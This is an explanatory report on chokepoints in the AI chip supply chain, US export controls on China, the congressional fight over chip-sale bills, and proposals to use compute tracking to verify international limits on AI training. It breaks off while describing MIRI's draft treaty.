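# Governance of the AI compute supply chain: chokepoints and the policies that address them

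## How AI hardware is made and used, and where suppliers are few

The AI compute supply chain is the series of companies and steps that turns a chip design into computing power for artificial intelligence. Developers need this power, usually called "compute", to train and run AI models. People measure it in operations or in chips. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI models. The four largest designers of these chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) are American, but none of them manufactures its own. They rely on specialist companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere, and at several steps only one, two or three companies can do the work.

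Governments have built policies around this concentration of suppliers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. It has revised the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. Some proposals would use the same chokepoints to record where chips go, or to check that countries keep to an agreed limit on AI development. Whether any of these measures can work depends first on industrial facts, such as who performs each step and how long a newcomer would need to learn it.

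### From a design to a finished chip

Engineers first describe the circuit of an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, in a programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks that signals will arrive on time. Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, from firms that sell designs but don't manufacture chips. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, an undated interactive chart, lists the American software vendors Cadence and Synopsys among the dominant firms at this stage, along with Arm, a Japanese-owned British firm that licenses designs. It gives US companies an 85% share of this stage and Chinese companies 5%, but these figures combine chip designers such as Nvidia with software vendors, so they are a poor guide to the software alone.

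A rival to the American design software would probably take years to develop. The software needs an accurate model of the factory that will make the chip, and vendors build those models by working with the factory on each new generation of its process. Yet CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended controls on design software and licensed designs only as a fallback to controls on chipmaking machines and materials. Deloitte, a consultancy, however, forecast that the software would become a chokepoint by 2026.

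To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, etches some material away, deposits more, and repeats the cycle many times. The projection step is called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines. Etching and deposition machines have more suppliers. The largest include Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The market is big enough to attract newcomers. Tokyo Electron's chief executive expected chipmakers to spend $150 billion or more on wafer-processing equipment in 2026, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online handbook with no named author.

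ASML itself relies on two German companies as sole suppliers, Carl Zeiss SMT for the optics and Trumpf for the laser. The Machine Behind AI estimates that replacing ASML would take more than ten years and reports no competing machine in development. The same handbook estimates more than five years to replace an insulating film made by the Japanese company Ajinomoto, which is used in the base on which an advanced chip sits. Competitors have been trying to match the film for over fifteen years. These are an anonymous writer's judgements and are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

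A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes the H100's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, on a version of its 5-nanometre process. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports estimates from the research firm TrendForce that TSMC had a record 72.5% of world foundry sales in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those figures cover all chips made under contract, including cheap parts for televisions. AI chips need the most advanced processes, where Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates TSMC's share at about 90%.

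Replacing TSMC would take years, even for a company that already has most of what it needs. Samsung has run an advanced foundry for a long time and remains a distant second. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. SMIC's quarterly sales have nearly caught up with those of Samsung's foundry ($3.01 billion against $3.26 billion), but this is weak evidence about the leading edge because sales figures combine older and newer kinds of chips.

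Several stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside the logic die. They have very dense connections to the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Three companies supply almost all HBM. Counterpoint Research put their revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron, which total more than 100% because of rounding (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Samsung's share was only 21% three months earlier, and SK hynix's was 64% a year earlier.

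Chip designers can move memory orders among SK hynix, Samsung and Micron fairly quickly, and *The Machine Behind AI* estimates that replacing SK hynix would take 6 to 18 months. Adding capacity takes longer, even for a company that knows the process. Kim (2026) reported in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* that Micron had brought forward first shipments from a new plant in Taiwan, from the end of 2027 to the middle of that year.

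A fourth supplier would most likely come from China. CXMT makes ordinary DRAM, the type of memory chip that HBM makers stack, and it took 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Its share had nearly doubled in the year to the second quarter. According to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), the company plans a second Beijing factory that would bring its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, not far short of Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. It is unclear how much of that capacity could be used for HBM, or how good the HBM would be. One Counterpoint analyst treats CXMT joining the big three as a matter of time, but the firm later projected that CXMT's share would slip as the Korean companies ship their newest HBM.

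Packaging is the last step in making the chip. TSMC places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a technique it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry finishes an H100-type logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but trade estimates collected by Epoch AI show it rising from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, close to a fivefold increase. An experienced firm with customers waiting can evidently expand packaging much faster than anyone could build a new EUV industry.

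Shortages and chokepoints are different. Shortages help investors decide where to build, but a government looking for control needs to know which suppliers could refuse an order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how packaging held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and how memory became the constraint during 2025. In 2025 the four big American designers bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. The rest of the logic production went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. An AI chip designer short of logic dies could therefore outbid a phone maker for them, whereas a designer short of HBM had to wait for new production lines. But TSMC made the overwhelming majority of the logic dies throughout, and it could refuse an order even when it had capacity to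 sell.

### From a finished chip to rented computing

An H100 must be built into a server before it can be used. Server makers and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro mount the chips on boards, commonly eight to a server, and add ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. The work takes skill, but firms in many countries do it, and a customer who lost one assembler could probably find another within months.

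Some servers go straight from the assembler to a large cloud company. Others pass through distributors, resellers and leasing firms, which may be small and new. Starting such a business takes little more than credit and a warehouse, so a seller that loses its supply can reappear under another name within weeks. Diversion, which means sending a chip to a user or place that its export approval did not cover, is easiest at this stage.

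The servers run in data centres, buildings with enough electricity and cooling for thousands of them to work together. Data centres take a few years to build, and many places can host them. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast discussion, that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years. That was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

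Many people who use H100s rent time on them over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. Until November 2026, US rules generally covered the movement of chips but not their rental. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies from restricted countries could therefore rent capacity in third countries, including some in Southeast Asia. Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of several American cloud providers. A renter who loses one provider only has to sign a contract with another.

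### Four tests for a chokepoint

A stage in the AI hardware supply chain is a chokepoint if it meets four conditions: nobody can make or use AI chips at scale without it, few suppliers control it, a replacement would take years to build, and a government willing to act has legal reach over the suppliers or over something they cannot do without. Writers on this subject often apply the term to any stage with a dominant firm, but the stricter definition is more useful to policymakers.

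| Stage | Indispensable? | Few suppliers? | Slow to replace? | Within a willing government's reach? | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | Yes | Yes: Cadence, Synopsys, Arm | Probably years | Yes: US and UK | Yes, but a weaker one |
| Chip design | Yes | Nvidia leads, with many others active | No | US firms only | No |
| EUV lithography | Yes, for the best chips | Yes: ASML alone | Over 10 years | Yes: Netherlands, and the US through American parts | Yes |
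| Other chipmaking tools | Yes | A few for each type | Years, varying by tool | Yes: US, Japan, Netherlands | Some of them |
| Ajinomoto's insulating film | Yes | Yes: one | Over 5 years | Japan; US reach doubtful | For Japan |
| Advanced fabrication | Yes | Yes: TSMC about 90% | Years | Yes: Taiwan, and the US through tools | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Yes: SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | One firm, 6–18 months; all three, years | Yes: South Korea and US | Yes, as a group |
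| Advanced packaging | Yes | Yes: mainly TSMC | Perhaps two years or more | Yes: Taiwan and US | Yes, but less lasting |
| Server assembly | Yes | No | Months | In part | No |
| Distribution | No: makers can sell direct | No | Weeks | In part | No |
| Data centres | Yes | No | A few years | Only with the host country or through the chips | No |
| Rented use | No: users can buy | No | Days | Through the data centre's operator | No |

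The replacement times for assembly, distribution and rental are estimates based on the nature of the work, and the "years" given for fabrication and design software is only a rough figure.

Chip design is not an effective chokepoint, although Nvidia dominates it. Google and Amazon have both designed their own AI chips, though chips are not their main business. Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon and Biren design them in China, and no US rule can remove that skill. Chinese designers lack a factory that can make their chips in quantity, which is a reason to aim policy at manufacturing.

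SK hynix alone is also not a chokepoint, despite holding half the HBM market. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose 12 percentage points in a single quarter, so a ban that bound only SK hynix would mostly benefit Samsung. The chokepoint is SK hynix, Samsung and Micron together, and a control works only if it binds all three. Ordinary DRAM looks about as concentrated as HBM, with the same three companies holding 88% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a Chinese entrant that Washington and Seoul cannot command is already selling ordinary DRAM in volume.

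Ajinomoto's film fails for a different reason, and only as a chokepoint for the US. It appears as hard to replace as many chipmaking tools. But a Japanese company developed the resin film and makes it itself, so it probably contains little American technology, and the US would have trouble controlling it under its own law without Japan's help. Design software passes all four tests but is a weaker chokepoint than lithography, because programs are easy to copy and old versions keep working, while an EUV machine weighs many tonnes and needs its maker's engineers.

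### The legal tools

The H100's logic die is made in Taiwan, its memory may come from South Korea, and neither has to enter the United States. To regulate them, the US government needs law that applies to technology across borders. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, provide it.

The basic instrument is the export licence, which a seller must obtain before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges applications under a stated policy, which matters as much as the licence requirement itself. Its 2023 rule on advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) set a presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. Group D:5 contains 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote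 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In January 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. Sales of those chips to Chinese buyers still required a licence, but the chance of getting one changed.

BIS has three ways of deciding who needs a licence:

- **By item.** The Commerce Control List gives each controlled product a number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a licence is necessary then depends on the product and the destination. Before November 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS now also uses the term "Super Intelligence semiconductors" for US chips of this class.
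- **By end user.** The Entity List names organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence, wherever they are. For advanced chips BIS also applies a headquarters test, so that a company with its head office or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even for a purchase in, say, Germany. A list of names has an obvious gap, since a listed company can buy through a subsidiary. BIS extended the list to majority-owned subsidiaries in September 2025, but it has suspended that extension until 10 January 2027.
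- **By end use.** Here the trigger is what the buyer will do with the goods. The newest example concerns chips bound for a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or another D:5 country. An exporter with "knowledge" of that use needs a licence, and the duty can also arise later if the data centre changes its customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out.

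These controls cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes and sells to a Chinese one only because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS treats a foreign-made item as subject to US export law if it is the direct product of certain American software, technology or equipment, even when the item contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip and told exporters to presume that all foreign chipmaking machines do, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. That presumption brings virtually every chipmaking machine in the world within the rule's scope, although the licence requirement applies only to particular machines, destinations and listed buyers.

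Under this rule, "within reach" covers more than "on American territory", which is why the table counts ASML and TSMC as within reach of the United States. The rule works because those companies need American inputs and customers. A foreign manufacturer that could do without both would still be subject to US law on paper but would have much less reason to obey it.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

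A control by item needs a number to separate the chips it covers from those in games consoles and laptops. The main one in US rules is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each value in a calculation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

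Multiplying by bit length stops the choice of number format from changing the result. The H100 performs about half as many operations at 16 bits as at 8 bits, roughly 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 again comes to about 15,800. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. Nvidia's sales material also lists a figure twice as large for the H100, but BIS excludes it because it assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data.

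For a data centre, BIS adds up the TPP of the chips a customer can access. The end-use control of November 2026 starts above 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or some 95 servers of eight, which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA. TPP doesn't measure a chip's memory or how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, so two chips with equal TPP can differ a good deal in practice.

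### Which kind of policy goes with which stage

Rules for foundries and packagers work mainly through their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out extra checks in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Since November 2026, foundries and packagers have needed a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres must now also be able to show who their customers are and who owns those customers, which regulators call know-your-customer checks.

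Some proposals would monitor the supply chain instead of restricting it. The notes to a draft treaty from the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It suggest starting by monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication and every later step up to server assembly, as well as key inputs such as EUV machines. The notes also suggest more caution about selling chipmaking equipment than about selling chips, on the grounds that a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can produce chips for many.

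| Stage | Kind of policy |
|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | Licences by item; basis for the foreign direct product rule |
| Chip design | Approval or authorisation of designers |
| Chipmaking tools and materials | Licences by item and by end user; foreign direct product rule |
| Fabrication | Checks on customers; licences for unapproved designers; proposed monitoring |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licences by item; proposed monitoring |
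| Packaging | Checks on customers; licences for unapproved designers; proposed monitoring |
| Server assembly | Licences for finished computers; proposed monitoring |
| Distribution | Licences by country; checks for diversion; proposed location verification |
| Data centres | Licences by end use; know-your-customer checks |
| Rented use | Limits on total computing power for customers from restricted countries |

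## Withhold or sell: two strategies toward China

Few people in Washington want China to have Nvidia's newest chips, but opinion is divided on older chips and chipmaking machines. Some want the United States and its allies to withhold both, so that China stays short of computing power. Others want American companies to sell China chips that are somewhat behind the best, so that Chinese developers keep depending on American technology. US policy has moved between these strategies since 2018, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to writing much of the withholding strategy into law.

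### The case for withholding

CSET worked out an early version of this strategy before the controls of October 2022. It observed that China's chip designers and factories receive heavy subsidies and spend them on foreign tools, materials, software and licensed designs, which only the US and its allies could supply. If those countries refuse to sell, China cannot use the subsidies to build a leading-edge factory and has to keep importing its best chips. CSET wanted BIS and its allied counterparts to presume denial of export licences for EUV machines, the most capable deep-ultraviolet machines, and masks and photoresists.

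CSET wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips for military and commercial reasons. If China made its own chips, it could use them for weapons and surveillance, and no one could cut off the supply. Leading-edge factories cost so much that only a few companies can run them at a profit, so a subsidised Chinese entrant might push out an American or allied company.

CSET proposed that the US withhold chipmaking tools from China but allow most chip sales. American companies could sell chips to China for peaceful commercial uses, and controls would remain for uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance.

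Many advocates of withholding now want to restrict the chips as well, partly because a peaceful buyer is hard to identify. Licensing records released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though they are mainly consumer internet businesses and the listing doesn't show that they would have used these chips for military work. An official applying CSET's distinction would have had trouble deciding which side they fall on.

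Three bills in Congress reflect this strategy. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking tools, the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to track chips abroad. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House, compares chip exports to arms exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that he told his committee the bill was about "the future of military warfare". Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said "there will be a winner" in the race to control machine intelligence, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

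Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disputes the claim that sales would make China dependent. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", he wrote in January 2026, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He expects China to build its own chip industry whatever the US does, but argues that this will take many years, during which American chips would help China's AI developers. Anthropic competes with those developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in whether the chips are sold.

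Controls on chipmaking tools and controls on chips support each other. A ban on chip sales alone would give Chinese buyers a strong reason to pay for domestic substitutes. If Chinese factories cannot get the tools to make those substitutes in quantity, the extra demand does much less to build up a rival industry. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead.

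The full argument runs as follows:

1. The amount of computing power that a country's developers can use has a large effect on how capable their AI is, and capable AI will bring military and economic power.
2. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips for itself, and it needs foreign tools to make more.
3. China's government will try to replace foreign suppliers whether or not American companies sell to it.
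4. The US and its allies can restrict tools and chips well enough, and for long enough, to keep China behind.

*Conclusion:* the US and its allies should withhold advanced tools and advanced chips.

The claim about China's intentions matters because, if American sales could lead Beijing to give up on its own chip industry, withholding chips might shorten the dependence that CSET wanted to prolong.

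### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling. He has an obvious financial interest, and has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, but his argument deserves attention on its merits. He made it at length to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026.

In *‘I take full responsibility’*, Huang said that restrictions on American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market". Chinese AI companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Huawei spends the money on better chips, and its customers find the faults and write the missing software. Eventually it has a product it can sell in other countries. Huang compared this with 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier, and said that the US must not give up leadership in AI infrastructure in the same way.

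Software is a large part of what Huang means by building on American technology. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the tools and code libraries that Nvidia has built up since 2007. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite some of its programs and retune them for speed. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to do that work, and fewer people work on improving Huawei's software.

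Huang also argued that the US government benefits when American technology is the world standard, because Washington then has more power to decide who gets the most advanced versions of it. The Korea Times reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, likened this approach to that of a drug dealer who hooks a customer to gain power over him.

Other supporters of sales say the revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. When the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, it asked for 25% of the proceeds. That brings money to the Treasury but leaves Nvidia with less from each sale to spend on research.

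David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act on different grounds. In January 2026 he endorsed a complaint on X that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". This objection is about who should decide on chip sales, and is not a reason to prefer selling. Someone who favours withholding could accept it, because a president with a free hand can stop sales as well as trade them for something else.

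Huang does not want to sell everything. He accepts that national security must set boundaries, and he says that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. With those limits included, the case for selling is:

1. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, above all Huawei's.
2. Those purchases give Huawei the money, experience and software developers that it needs to compete with American companies in China and elsewhere.
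3. Sales to China bring American companies money for research and keep Chinese developers on American software.
4. These gains outweigh the risk from letting China have chips below the best.

*Conclusion:* American companies should sell chips to China, within limits set by national security.

None of this supports selling chipmaking machines, which Huang did not mention in either of his statements to Congress that week. Anyone who worries about Huawei's growth has a reason to keep those machines away from the factories that make Huawei's chips. Withholding the machines while selling chips to China, as CSET proposed, is therefore consistent.

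### The facts in dispute

The protected-market argument depends heavily on how many AI chips China can make. Suppose, for illustration, Chinese companies want a million chips a year and Huawei can supply 300,000. Huawei will probably sell all 300,000 whether or not Nvidia sells the rest, so a ban on Nvidia gives Huawei few extra sales. If Huawei could supply 900,000, Nvidia would be taking customers from it, and a ban would help Huawei a great deal. Even in the first case, Huawei gains something from a ban, because it can charge more and its customers have to learn its software. But it can't turn the higher profits into many more chips without the tools to expand production.

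According to The Business Times, supporters of controls cite earlier testimony that the controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips. This is plausible because so much of the chipmaking equipment comes from abroad, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what Chinese factories would have produced without the controls.

It is also uncertain how much the controls leak. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott complained at the same hearing that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Supporters of sales reply that smuggling cases prove that controls leak, but not that tighter ones would hold. That is correct, but a control that leaks can still work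 if few chips get through compared with what Chinese companies would have bought openly, so the quantity of chips matters much more than the number of scandals.

Leakage also weakens the case for selling. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still writes for CUDA and is not buying from Huawei, so the rules protect Huawei's home market less than they appear to on paper.

People who disagree about the value of older chips often compare them with different things. Someone who wants to sell the H200 can compare it with newer American chips. It is one generation behind Blackwell, and Nvidia now sells a still newer line, Vera Rubin, so a seller can say that China would remain well behind the United States. Someone who wants to withhold the H200 compares it with the chips China could get otherwise. If Huawei's chips are worse or scarce, the H200 adds a lot to China's computing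 power even though Americans have something better. The comparison with China's alternatives seems the right one for estimating what a sale does for China, while the comparison with American chips is more relevant to whether the US stays ahead.

Quantity also matters, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them and paying for the extra electricity. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. The H200 has the same peak processing performance as the H100 (15,832 TPP), with more memory. If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have totalled about 13.9 billion TPP (880,000 × 15,832), more than 1,100 times the amount at which BIS now controls chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

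None of those chips had shipped by May, and the Chinese government seems to be part of the reason. Nvidia told investors in August that China had restricted sales of some H200 products that the US had licensed. This complicates the argument that American sales would create dependence, since a government that turns away licensed chips is evidently aware of the risk and is itself protecting Huawei's home market. It also complicates some arguments against sales, because China cannot get much of a boost from chips it declines to import.

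The dependence remains, though. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026, so Chinese customers were still buying in large amounts. It is less clear whether Washington could use that dependence, because it would have to threaten to stop the sales, and carrying out that threat would send every customer to Huawei. Beijing can foresee this, so it has good reason to limit purchases now.

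The argument that sales to China fund research is stronger against controls on chipmaking tools than against controls on chips, because losing Chinese customers would hurt ASML more than Nvidia. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Nvidia has told investors to expect none, so its plans do not appear to depend on Chinese sales, although more revenue would presumably still help. CSET anticipated that controls would reduce sales and proposed public research funding, partly to compensate the companies affected.

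The value of a delay depends on how long a lead has to last. Suppose that being a year ahead in AI at a critical moment brings a lasting advantage, for instance because AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. Then even a leaky control that delays China by a year could be worth imposing, and Huawei's long-run success matters less. If the benefits of AI instead arrive over decades, as those of electricity did, a year's delay is worth little and it matters more who supplies the world's hardware in 2040. Rubio said the American lead "has to be sustained", which implies a policy without an end date. Congress has not clearly settled on such a policy. Lau and colleagues describe the revised AI OVERWATCH Act as a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months.

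### How US policy has moved since 2018

The early measures targeted particular companies. An August 2018 law barred US federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's advanced chips without a licence, and that December it added SMIC to the Entity List. Other Chinese companies could still buy advanced American chips, and most Chinese chip factories could still buy American tools.

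In October 2022 BIS switched to controls that covered all of China. It required licences to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, and chipmaking tools to any factory there that made chips beyond certain technical limits. For logic chips, the limit covered processes of 14 or 16 nanometres and below that use three-dimensional transistors. BIS also restricted the help that American citizens and residents could give such factories. It reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories and case by case for foreign-owned ones. These controls went further than CSET's plan because they also restricted sales of advanced chips to commercial buyers.

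After months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration partly shifted toward selling in December 2025, when it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. It did not allow sales of Blackwell chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have.

Policy tightened again in November 2026. On 16 November BIS issued a rule to restrict the chips used to provide computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 23 November it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that was a major Nvidia customer, and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. By December a Chinese company could still in principle obtain an H200 under an American licence, but Nvidia had said it was no longer shipping the chip to China, and Beijing had discouraged companies from buying it.

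The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of the controls argue that limited access to computing power slows China's development of AI, including for military use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls push Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The two sides disagree partly about how quickly Chinese firms can produce competitive chips in large numbers.

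### The defence bill

Advocates of withholding have tried to write their strategy into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for the last half century, so a measure attached to it has a good chance of becoming law.

In an earlier attempt in 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before their makers could send them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill. A year later Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first. Banks asked him at the hearing how this fitted with Nvidia's lobbying, and Huang said he did not know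 the bill's details.

Banks then took up the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved Mast's version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and in July Banks got the measure into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The House bill had no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Supporters therefore had to get the restrictions included during negotiations over a common text, when the White House usually asks for final changes.

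They appear to have succeeded. House and Senate leaders approved adding the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, and Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland's anonymous sources. The bills had changed little, although negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's rules on maintaining machines already in China.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had neither published nor passed the final defence bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on 3 December that negotiations were continuing and that the text might come out over the weekend (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune had begun the process for a vote on a larger package that could combine the defence bill with government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December. The main dispute was over money for the war with Iran,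 so the chip measures could still fail over an unrelated issue.

Trump might sign the measures even if he dislikes them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president wants the military spending too much to veto the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. He gave that estimate before news of Scott's agreement, which probably raised the odds.

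If the package fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Several leading Democrats, including Senators Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, already support tighter controls.

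## The case for using the supply chain to verify limits on AI

Supporters of withholding chips from China and supporters of selling them both want the United States to stay ahead. Another group of researchers, less concerned with who leads, thinks that governments may one day want to limit AI development and that the hardware supply chain would let them check one another's compliance.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning that most later proposals build on. It argues that computing power is easier to govern than AI's data, algorithms or researchers because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies produce it.

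### The four properties of compute

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their physical size and electricity use. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. A regulator can look for such sites in satellite images and building permits. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, and in 2024 most large data centres held mainly general-purpose hardware.

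Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who can cut off access. A regulator can therefore deny computing power to a developer who breaks the rules. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run. That lets a regulator write a limit as a number and work out whether a given cluster could have exceeded it:

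total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

Nobody can measure the talent of a research team in this way.

Because suppliers are concentrated, a regulator could collect most of the necessary records from a handful of companies. This concentration also makes it hard to build a secret factory for untracked chips, which Sastry and colleagues call "ghost chips".

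A regulator has reason to watch the hardware instead of waiting to see how people use the finished model. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, but a copy of it can run on a few, and people can share or steal copies. A government therefore has the best chance of noticing a leading model while a developer is training it.

### Following a chip from the factory to the data centre

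The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

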